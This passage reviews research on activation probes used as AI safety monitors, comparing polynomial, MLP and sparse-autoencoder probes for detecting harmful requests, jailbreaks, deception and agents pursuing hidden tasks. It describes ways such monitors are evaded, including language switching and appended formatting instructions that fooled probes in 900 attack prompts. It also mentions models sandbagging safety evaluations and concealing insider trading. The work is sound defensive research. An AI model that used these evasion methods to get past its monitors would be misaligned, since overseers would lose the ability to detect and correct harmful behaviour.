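The polynomial's gains on some kinds of harm are larger than its average gain. At layer 40 of Gemma, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 79.0% on prompts about individuals' private information, and from 67.1% to 76.3% on prompts about social stereotypes. These percentages are consistent with totals of 81 and 76 prompts, which would mean the polynomial got eight and seven more right. It did not flag more benign prompts.

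The best evidence for the polynomial probe comes from datasets it wasn't trained on. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and applied them unchanged to ToxicChat. The linear probe caught 78.7% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others, while the polynomial caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the polynomial raised detection from 85.4% to 90.0% and slightly lowered false alarms, from 32.6% to 32.0%. These false positive rates are far too high for deployment, partly because the datasets define harm differently. But the polynomial improved both error rates on both datasets, so its extra terms captured more than quirks of WildGuardMix. The team ran this test on only one layer of one model.

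### MLP probes and agents with a hidden task

An MLP probe creates a curved boundary in another way:

s = w₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units solve the safety-check example, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is again 1 when exactly one feature is present. In practice, designers use many more, and a probe with 256 hidden units has about 256 times as many weights as a linear one.

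Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared the two on a difficult distribution shift. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false, then tested them on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary job and, in half of the runs, also pursues a hidden task. After each step, they appended a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They scored the activations once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes.", and used the difference between the two scores.

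The linear and MLP probes read the last token at six layers and average the results. The axial and covariance probes read every token of the final question and answer. The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and then across layers, while the covariance probe measures which features tend to occur on the same tokens. The table gives the share of steps each probe flagged after the agent began its hidden task, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless steps in the same test.

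| Model | Weights, linear | Weights, MLP | Linear | MLP | Axial | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 16,134 | 4.1 million | 18.7% | 23.2% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 24,582 | 6.3 million | 16.1% | 28.6% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 49,158 | 12.6 million | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 29.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 43,014 | 11.0 million | 16.4% | 30.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |

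The MLP beat the linear probe on three of these four models, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probe beat every other probe. Choosing a probe using validation data from the training collection would have led to the wrong choice. In the tuning runs on Ultra, the single-layer linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.982 for the MLPs and more than 0.997 for the axial and covariance probes. On Kimi K3, the linear probes scored slightly higher than the MLPs on validation data (0.923 against 0.917), but the MLP detected nearly twice as many steps as the linear probe in the agent test.

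Both simple probes may have been under-tuned. The linear probe's loss was still falling at the highest learning rate the team tried, so this may be another case of a weak linear baseline. The MLP used settings chosen on a different model, and other settings would have raised its validation AUROC on Kimi K3 to 0.946.

The number of weights doesn't explain the results on Kimi K3. The covariance probe has 5.5 million weights, half as many as the MLP, but detected more than twice as many steps. It reads more tokens, and it can also detect whether two features occur on the same tokens, which Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial can't do because it uses only the average activation. Suppose features a and b are each present on half of the tokens. Their averages are 0.5 whether they occur on the same tokens or on different ones, but their covariance is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second.

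A flexible probe may overfit when there is little training data. Oldfield and colleagues expect that both polynomials and MLPs may need stronger regularisation in that case, but they didn't test small training sets.

In the Gemma 3 experiments of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the linear probe's AUROC was nearly perfect, which left an MLP with 256 hidden units almost no room to improve on it. A probe on the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, compared with at least 0.994 on 50 components, and the paper concludes from this gap that deception is not a single direction. But a linear probe on 50 components still reads a single direction, its weight vector. The gap shows that this direction differs from the one along which activations vary most.

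### When the probe does the computing

Interpretability researchers have long been wary of flexible probes. If an MLP detects harm in the safety-check example, the model may represent only a and b, and the probe may have computed the combination itself. The probe's accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model has a concept of harm. A linear probe can also combine features, but only by adding them up, so its success is stronger evidence that the model represents the concept.

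The usual reply is that only a monitor's verdicts matter. A separate text classifier does all the computation itself, and nobody objects to that. This reply seems right, though incomplete. If a polynomial probe catches more attacks at the same false positive rate, the operator has no reason to care which part of the system computed the product.

The polynomial's transparent formula also doesn't establish what the model represents. An operator can calculate exactly how much each pair of activation entries added to a score, which is much harder with an MLP. But the score is spread over millions of tiny contributions, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily read such an explanation. When a prompt requested instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the second-degree score on Gemma was 18.11, and the most influential pairs contributed 0.005 each.

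The more serious worry is that a flexible probe has more ways to exploit spurious cues. Simple probes exploit them too. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied on typical phrasings and trigger words. In one set of tests on four datasets, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 18% and 37% when the researchers controlled for these patterns. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing every new probe with a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't give the label away. This check is at least as necessary for an MLP, because it can learn combinations of cues as well as single ones.

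### Verdicts on data nobody has tested

The reply about correct verdicts assumes that the developer can check them on the kinds of inputs the monitor will receive. Suppose the training data include the first three requests about the safety check but not the fourth. The linear score a + b − 0.5 and the polynomial a + b − 2ab − 0.5 both classify those three correctly. They disagree only on the missing request, where the linear probe raises a false alarm. If a and b were instead two separate signs of an attack, a request with both might be the most dangerous, and the polynomial would miss it. A more flexible probe can fit the same examples with more rules, and the developer can't tell from those examples which rule will hold on other inputs.

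Polynomials are also very sensitive to unusually large activations. If an activation lies twice as far along a direction as the training examples did, its contribution to a linear score doubles, while a fifth-degree term grows 32-fold. The results on ToxicChat show no sign of this problem, but a prompt designed to produce extreme activations would be a harder test.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that even a flexible probe can't, in principle, catch a model that misbehaves only on a trigger that works like a pseudorandom function. No efficient method can tell such a function's outputs from random ones, so no efficiently trained probe can do better than guessing on new inputs. An MLP could memorise the training examples and give a false sense of security. The warning is sound for the worst case, but it applies to linear probes too, and the paper accepts that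 nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler.

More varied training data can help when a more flexible probe doesn't. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also tested linear probes on honest and deceptive answers in unfamiliar styles, such as slang and sarcasm. On the largest Gemma 3 model, probes trained only on plain answers fell to chance. Probes trained on four other styles as well had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. Another option is to train separate linear probes for different kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. They chose the probe for each kind after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit.

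Like a linear probe, an MLP probe may need a new threshold when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed across model updates. The MLP's threshold failed the paper's test in seven of nine cases and the linear probe's in eight, although the MLP's AUROC never moved by more than 0.008. Resetting the threshold brought the false positive rate back to between half and twice its target in all nine cases for both probes.

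## Sparse autoencoder features on 113 datasets

An MLP probe has to learn its hidden layer from labelled examples, and a developer may have only a few dozen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a hidden layer already trained, without labels, on billions of tokens of ordinary text, so a probe on top of it only has to learn which features matter. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification tasks. They found no consistent advantage for SAE probes over ordinary ones, even with very little data or many wrong labels, where they had most expected one.

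### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis. As He, Shu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Llama Scope*, it combines the linear representation hypothesis with the claims that only a few features are present at a time and that there are more features than the activation has entries. The features therefore can't each have their own entry.

An SAE tries to recover the features in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a list f of latents, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the formulas are

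f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, 2.0 stays 2.0 and 0.3 becomes 0. Each latent also has its own column in W_dec, a direction that the decoder adds in proportion to the latent's value. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

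The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Older SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values instead, which also shrinks the latents that should be active. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents and need no sparsity penalty.

Sparsity matters because features that are present at the same time can interfere with each other. Suppose an activation has two entries and represents three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction gets 2, −1 and −1. The threshold sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the activation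 is (1, 1.73) and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The SAE identifies the right features, but at half their strength. An activation with thousands of entries has much more room for features, but the interference still grows with the number present at once.

An SAE's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where an activation has 3,584 entries. These SAEs had widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million.

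### Why latents might help a probe

An SAE never rebuilds the activation perfectly, so its latents contain less information than the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do slightly worse than ordinary probes when clean training data are plentiful, but hoped they would do better when the data are poor.

The reasoning is that a probe with fewer inputs is less able to fit wrong labels. A linear probe on d numbers can generally fit any labels on up to d + 1 examples. With 3,584 raw entries, it can fit 1,024 training examples perfectly even if 30% of the labels are wrong. With 16 latents, it can fit any labels on only 17 examples. Regularisation also restricts the raw probe, but it applies the same rule to all directions, whereas an SAE is supposed to provide meaningful ones. If one latent already represents "this sentence is ungrammatical", a handful of examples should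 be enough to find it, and the probe would have few other latents it could use to fit wrong labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the activation of the text's last token.
2. Average every latent over the positive training examples, and again over the negative ones.
3. Keep the k latents whose two averages differ most. They mainly used k = 16 and k = 128.
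4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those k values.

The result is a small neural network with a frozen hidden layer. JumpReLU computes each latent separately, so a probe on 128 latents needs only about 459,000 multiplications per token, compared with 470 million for the whole encoder of a 131,000-latent SAE. A TopK SAE would normally need the whole encoder, because whether a latent stays active depends on the values of all the others.

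Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the selection rule in step 3 doesn't correct for differences in scale between latents. A latent that averages 40 on positives and 36 on negatives ranks above one that is always 1 on positives and 0 on negatives, even though the first may vary widely and the second separates the classes perfectly. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that correcting for scale helps with fewer than 32 latents but makes no difference with more. The correction might therefore have slightly improved the k = 16 probes.

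### The quiver test

The 113 tasks are deliberately varied. They include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a text contains the phrase "living room", which sport an athlete plays, whether a message is spam, and whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes five competitors, all of which read the raw activation of the last token:

- logistic regression;
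- logistic regression on the main principal components;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers.

Comparing the best SAE probe with the best competitor on each task's test data would answer the wrong question, because a developer has to choose a probe before seeing how it does in use. The researchers therefore treated each method as an arrow in a quiver. They first chose the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its test AUROC. Then they added the SAE probes to the quiver, chose again in the same way, and recorded the difference. Three made-up tasks show how much the procedure matters:

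| Task | Best baseline, validation / test | SAE probe, validation / test | Gain if validation decides | Gain if test decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.87 | −0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0 | +0.01 |
| C | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.80 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The SAE probe is better on two of the three tasks, but adding it to the set of candidate methods brings no improvement on average. If we chose the method for each task by its test score, adding a candidate could never lower the result, so even a useless one would look slightly helpful.

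The test is biased against SAE probes, because adding them to the quiver creates more chances to select a probe on a lucky validation score. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse. A smaller bias favored the SAE probes, because the researchers used test scores from the standard tasks to choose k and the SAE.

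### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in average test AUROC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No advantage |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No advantage, though chosen more often at the extremes |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No advantage, though best on some tasks |
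| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test data | No advantage, and clearly worse on translated text |

In the standard result, the quiver still chose a baseline on 99 tasks, so nothing changed on those. The whole fall in the average must come from the other 14, where SAE probes did worse on average than the baselines they replaced, even though validation data favoured the SAE probes.

With very few examples, the quiver chose SAE probes most of the time. This isn't evidence that they were better, because most methods had a perfect validation score at those sizes and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. The tie-breaking does make the scarce-data test fairly direct. At the smallest sizes, the test mostly compares a developer who uses an SAE probe by default with one who uses only other methods, and the first had no advantage.

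In an earlier forum post, the researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, calling SAE probes a useful addition to the toolkit after a two-week project on about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets, and with more labels flipped, they did so on more than 60%.

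An SAE probe that wins only 35% of the time can still be useful if the developer can tell when it will win. In the first post, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a later post by the same team, reports that when they used validation scores to choose between methods on the noisy datasets, they could no longer reliably pick the better one. They concluded that their earlier choices had probably been right by chance. The first post's label-noise comparison also used only logistic regression as a baseline, and the team picked the SAE after seeing which one beat the baselines most often.

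### A latent that knows only English

On the eight shifted tasks, the test data differ from the training data by design. One probe was trained to identify the gender of historical figures and tested on fictional characters. Others were trained to detect a phrase in English and tested on the text in another language. These language-shift tasks were the ones where SAE probes did much worse than ordinary probes.

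The researchers traced one failure to a single latent. It detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. When they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. In the first post, they suggest that this is because the Gemma SAEs learned mainly from English text. An ordinary probe can use whatever the model's representations of the phrase have in common across languages, while an SAE probe can use only the SAE's latents. An attacker could easily exploit this weakness in a monitor by switching languages.

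The other possible explanation was that the probes relied on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the label. A readable latent should make that easy to fix. The researchers had GPT-4o describe what each latent responds to and had another model, o1, rank the latents by how relevant the descriptions sounded. They could then drop the ones at the bottom. Here are four of the eight latents for "living room":

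| Description of the latent (shortened) | Rank by o1 | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations and indoor spaces | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms and computer components | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Pruning should remove latents like the seventh-ranked one, which does very well in English but worse than guessing in French. But the latent that o1 ranked last did best in French, and no one has identified why. Pruning helped on two of the three tasks reported and failed on the third. Where it helped, the gain was small compared with the loss from the shift, so spurious latents can't be the main problem.

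### Width, sparsity and the number of latents

Probes that used more latents nearly always had a higher AUROC, but the gains tapered off at around 500 latents. SAE width hardly mattered, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better on average. The width result contradicts the first forum post, in which the widest SAE did best.

L0 mattered more, and SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, presumably because they discard less information. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same pattern in their spam experiments, where an SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408. This is awkward for SAE probing, since sparsity is supposed to make latents meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced TopK SAEs, found a similar conflict in that a higher L0 improved probes but made simple explanations of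 the latents worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, using Gemma-2-2B. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction error had clearly improved over the same period, so it seems to be a poor guide to how useful the latents are for probing.

A more basic doubt is whether the latents' meanings contribute anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with baselines built from random features. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the random features matched the trained SAEs on sparse probing, the task of classifying texts with a few latents. The same paper cites a finding that two training runs of one SAE share only about 30% of their features. If the latents a probe selects overlap as little, two developers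 with the same model, data and recipe could get quite different monitors.

The replication on Llama-3.1-8B used a Llama Scope SAE with 128,000 latents at layer 16 of 32. SAE probes again brought no improvement under standard conditions or with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, although they did unusually well on a few tasks. The replication didn't include the tests on shifted data. The SAE had an L0 of only 55. The Gemma results suggest this is fairly low for probing, so a denser SAE might have done somewhat better.

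### Reading more than the last token

Each of these probes reads a single token. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed a raw-activation baseline on one dataset. They took the maximum of each latent over the whole text, and did the same for each entry of the raw activations. Taking the maximum suits latents, because it shows roughly whether a feature appeared anywhere in the text, but it doesn't suit raw entries, whose maximum has no such meaning.

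Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better baseline, the kind of attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested. They describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but the published table lists 46. The averages below are calculated from that table, using k = 128 and the SAE with an L0 of 408.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over 46 datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline, last token | 0.934 |
| SAE probe, last token | 0.919 |
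| SAE probe, maximum over tokens | 0.924 |
| Attention probe on raw activations | 0.940 |

Last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 1 of the 46 datasets (2.2%). Max-pooling raised this to 9 datasets (19.6%), but it fell to 4 (8.7%) when the baselines included the attention probe and both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions. The published scores reproduce these counts if a win means a lead of more than 0.005.

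Pooling helped both kinds of probe on tasks such as recognising happy tweets, where the last-token baseline had an AUROC of 0.787, the pooled SAE probe 0.853 and the attention probe 0.851. It lowered scores where the answer depends on how the parts of a text relate to each other. In telling whether two sentences are logically unrelated, the baseline scored 0.856, the pooled SAE probe 0.742 and the attention probe 0.844. An attention probe can learn to put most of its weight on the end of the text in such cases, but a maximum over tokens can't.

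The win rates also make SAE probes look weaker than they are, because many of the tasks are too easy. On 19 of the 46 datasets, the last-token baseline scored at least 0.995, so no probe could beat it by more than 0.005. The pooled SAE probe won on nine of the other 27, or a third, and four of those wins remained when the attention probe was included in the comparison. The pooled SAE probe still does worse on average.

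Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results for SAE probes on safety-related data, using pooled latents that they converted to ones and zeros with a threshold. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the threshold, it made their SAE probes worse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 SAE studies. They agree that the choice of baseline matters, since Gallifant and colleagues compared their probes only with last-token baselines. But they caution that the two studies also differ in model, data, feature selection and classifier, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

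### Finding mistakes in the data

In the first forum post, the researchers were most enthusiastic about using latents to inspect datasets such as CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single latent from the million-latent SAE detected ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC of 0.76, and many of its apparent mistakes were sentences like "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences. The models' majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them, although the verdicts depended on the wording of the question.

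On the sentences whose labels seemed wrong, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent SAE probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. Over all 1,000 sentences, the three were about equally accurate, because the latent was less accurate outside the mislabelled quarter. Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences. "An example of these substances be tobacco" was near the top of both lists of suspected labelling errors.

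The second case was a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. Here, too, the researchers found a way to detect the problem without the SAE. When they ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

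The team still thinks this kind of inspection is the best current case for SAEs. Examples and descriptions for each latent are available on public sites such as Neuronpedia, so checking a suspicious latent takes minutes. An ordinary probe gives only one direction to inspect, and inspecting it may miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important cue. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further and uses latents, without a probe, as automatic labels for exploring text collections.

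However, the descriptions need checking. GPT-4o described the punctuation latent as responding to statistical data and measurements. It described another latent, which identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, as responding to the names of researchers. A developer who read only the descriptions would have missed the punctuation shortcut and suspected a shortcut in the Italy latent that may not exist.

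### What the 113 tasks leave out

The inspection also revealed shortcuts in the benchmark. One latent, which seemed to track text length, separated each of three news categories from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.99. Tasks like these are useless for distinguishing good probes from bad ones. The collection has nevertheless become a standard test for new SAEs and is available on PyPI as *SAE Probes Benchmark*. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used it with probes on one, two or five latents. Such probes measure how cleanly an SAE isolates a concept, but they don't show whether the SAE is worth adding to a monitor.

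A commenter on the team's later post objected that SAE probes might do worse than the baselines even with a perfect SAE. All the Gemma-2-9B probes read layer 20, which was the best layer for the baselines on average. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak cues at layer 20, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. The same problem arises when a concept consists of many features. One of the researchers conceded that choosing the layer separately for each method would be fairer, but would be surprised if it made a big difference. The objection also matters less for monitoring than for judging SAEs as a scientific tool, since a monitor's operator gains nothing from latents that are faithful to the model but worse at catching attacks.

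The larger limitation for monitoring is that only a few of the tasks, such as detecting toxic chat messages and hate speech, resemble what a safety monitor looks for. Most of the texts are short, such as headlines, tweets, single sentences and names, and none of the tasks involves a long conversation or an agent at work. The main measure is AUROC throughout, so the results don't show how the probes compare at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

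Goodfire, an interpretability company that later got better results from SAE probes on personal data, argues that evaluations like this one undervalue SAE probes by using clean labels and test data close to the training data. This criticism is not quite fair to Kantamneni and colleagues, who flipped up to half of the labels and altered the test data on eight tasks. But they flipped the labels at random, while human annotators tend to repeat the same mistakes. Random flips therefore can't show whether a probe on a few latents handles annotators' mistakes better or worse than an ordinary probe.

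## Sparse autoencoder features for harmful requests and deception

Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research have compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations for detecting things a safety monitor would look for. SAE probes did better in some of the comparisons at Anthropic and OpenAI, but worse at DeepMind and Apollo. Differences in pooling explain part of the disagreement, and the text used to train each SAE may explain some of the rest. On unfamiliar data, probes on raw activations have usually been more reliable.

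### Jailbreaks missing from the training data

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the hardest test, which was to build a probe that recognises harmful intent in a prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the jailbreak succeeds. They expected a probe on a few sparse autoencoder latents to rely less on spurious correlations in the training set.

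The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, the team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and wrapped other harmful text in innocent tasks. For example, a request to count the words in a bomb-making question was labelled harmless. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The probes read layer 20, and taking each feature's maximum over the prompt generally worked best.

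An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on out-of-distribution prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on new prompts similar to the training data but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set, where the team had hoped latents would be most useful. SAE probes had almost no room to outperform the linear probe, but they could have matched it.

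The comparison slightly favours the raw probe because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the two collections, such as prompts ending in brackets. Without that cleaning, the raw probe might have relied on those differences. The team gave SAE research lower priority partly because of this test and partly because SAEs had failed on other practical tasks.

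### Bioweapons prompts in Korean and base64

An earlier study at Anthropic was more encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The probes' inputs came from the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. The training prompts and most of the test sets were synthetic, with the exception of a test set called "human".

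One synthetic set contained prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. But raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better than SAE latents on the "human" set. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat this work as preliminary.

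Other teams found the opposite when they changed the language. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a "living room" latent failed in French. Tillman and Mossing, who worked with GPT-4o at OpenAI, found that SAE probes trained on English passages generalised poorly to other languages. The SAE behind Anthropic's 0.96 result may explain the difference, since biology data made up 90% of its training mixture. Probes built on a general-purpose SAE may not be as robust.

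The latents also exposed a serious weakness in both kinds of probe, and in this case the SAE was more useful for testing the monitor than for running it. One latent was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with quotations from journals, and it pushed the SAE probe strongly towards classifying a prompt as harmless. Bricken and colleagues took 300 harmful prompts that both probes had classified correctly with high confidence and paired each with three such instructions, making 900 attacks. Almost all of them worked against the SAE probe, and they worked against the raw probe as well. The team also looked for an attack by inspecting the raw probe's largest weights, but the polite phrases it found, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

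### How much of the gain is pooling?

Tillman and Mossing's results on familiar data look better for SAEs. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, 10,000 answers to factual questions labelled right or wrong, and about 10,000 film reviews. Their SAE had 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token. They took each latent's maximum over the text, kept the 1,000 latents that differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression. With enough data, this classifier generally beat a linear probe on the last token's raw activation. It did not beat the linear probe on film reviews when examples were scarce, probably because the last token summarises the sentiment and the other tokens mostly add noise.

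The maximum over tokens seems to be responsible for much of the gain. Latents from the last token alone did substantially worse on the moderation data. It also made no real difference whether Tillman and Mossing applied the SAE's activation function before taking the maximum. Without that function, latent j is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries, e_j·x_t + c_j, and the probe's score is

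f = b + Σ_j a_j max_t (e_j·x_t + c_j)

This is close to the MultiMax probe from the Gemini study, but with 1,000 heads whose directions come from the SAE rather than labelled examples. The SAE provides directions along which a maximum is meaningful, but sparsity seems to contribute little at run time.

A fairer baseline would therefore be a raw-activation probe that can also find evidence anywhere in the text. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the maximum of each raw activation entry across the text, which didn't help, and averaging rescaled activations, which did much worse than using only the last token. They didn't try an attention probe. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, adding that baseline eliminated more than half of the pooled SAE probe's wins.

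Bricken and colleagues also found that latents beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset only with max pooling. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind used max pooling too, so pooling can't explain their negative result. Their probes used far fewer latents than OpenAI's, and their main test was on unfamiliar prompts. OpenAI's results were also less favourable on shifted data. Tillman and Mossing tested two categories of harmful content under two shifts, from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than probes on last-token raw activations that had the same score on familiar data.

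### Asking the model before reading it

Tillman and Mossing got better results by asking the model a question than by using an SAE. They put the passage into a new prompt that asked, for example, whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token's raw activation. This prompted probe needed the fewest labelled examples. It roughly matched the SAE probe when data were plentiful, and it generalised no worse than the ordinary probe in any of the four shift tests. Combining the question with SAE latents did not substantially improve results further.

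Adding a question makes the monitor use more compute, because the method rewrites the conversation as plain text and the model has to process it again. Suppose an operator checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten categories, with a 40-token question for each. If the questions come after the conversation, the model can process the conversation once for all ten, which takes about 1,400 extra tokens in total. If they come before it, the model has to process the conversation again for each question, which takes about 10,400. Tillman and Mossing found that questions at the end worked almost as well. Anthropic's suffix probe uses even less compute because the model doesn't process the prompt twice.

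Another risk when monitoring for deception is that the question could prompt the model to hide it. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of this in GPT-4o, but they point out that a probe that only reads the original computation can't give the model such a signal. They also mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly outperformed their best probes, though it had more training data.

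### Lies of a different kind

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) tested several probes for strategic deception on Llama-3.3-70B, including logistic regression and probes on SAE latents. The test cases included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive answers from unrelated conversations, but the methods were about equally good at distinguishing deceptive answers from honest ones.

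More recently, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also found only small differences when they trained the same kinds of probe on raw activations and on 131,072 latents from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. The training data were 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and each test used a different kind of lie. At test time, they averaged over the tokens of the answer.

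The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression. The "matched data" columns are for probes trained on one half of each test set and tested on the other. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last answer was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | Raw | SAE | Raw, matched data | SAE, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
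| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Switching from raw activations to latents changed the AUROC by at most 0.05, while training on matched data raised it by 0.13 to 0.45. The follow-up question can't account for that increase, because probes that also used the question but were trained on the original examples scored only 0.41 to 0.58. In the last row, the probes trained on unmatched data did worse than guessing, so they had learned something negatively correlated with this kind of lie.

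### Does the SAE discard the evidence?

SAE probes may lose because the reconstruction leaves out evidence. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, a raw linear probe's score, without the constant, has two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

A probe that reads only the reconstruction cannot use the last term. To test whether this matters, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on x̂, which did significantly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts than probes trained on x.

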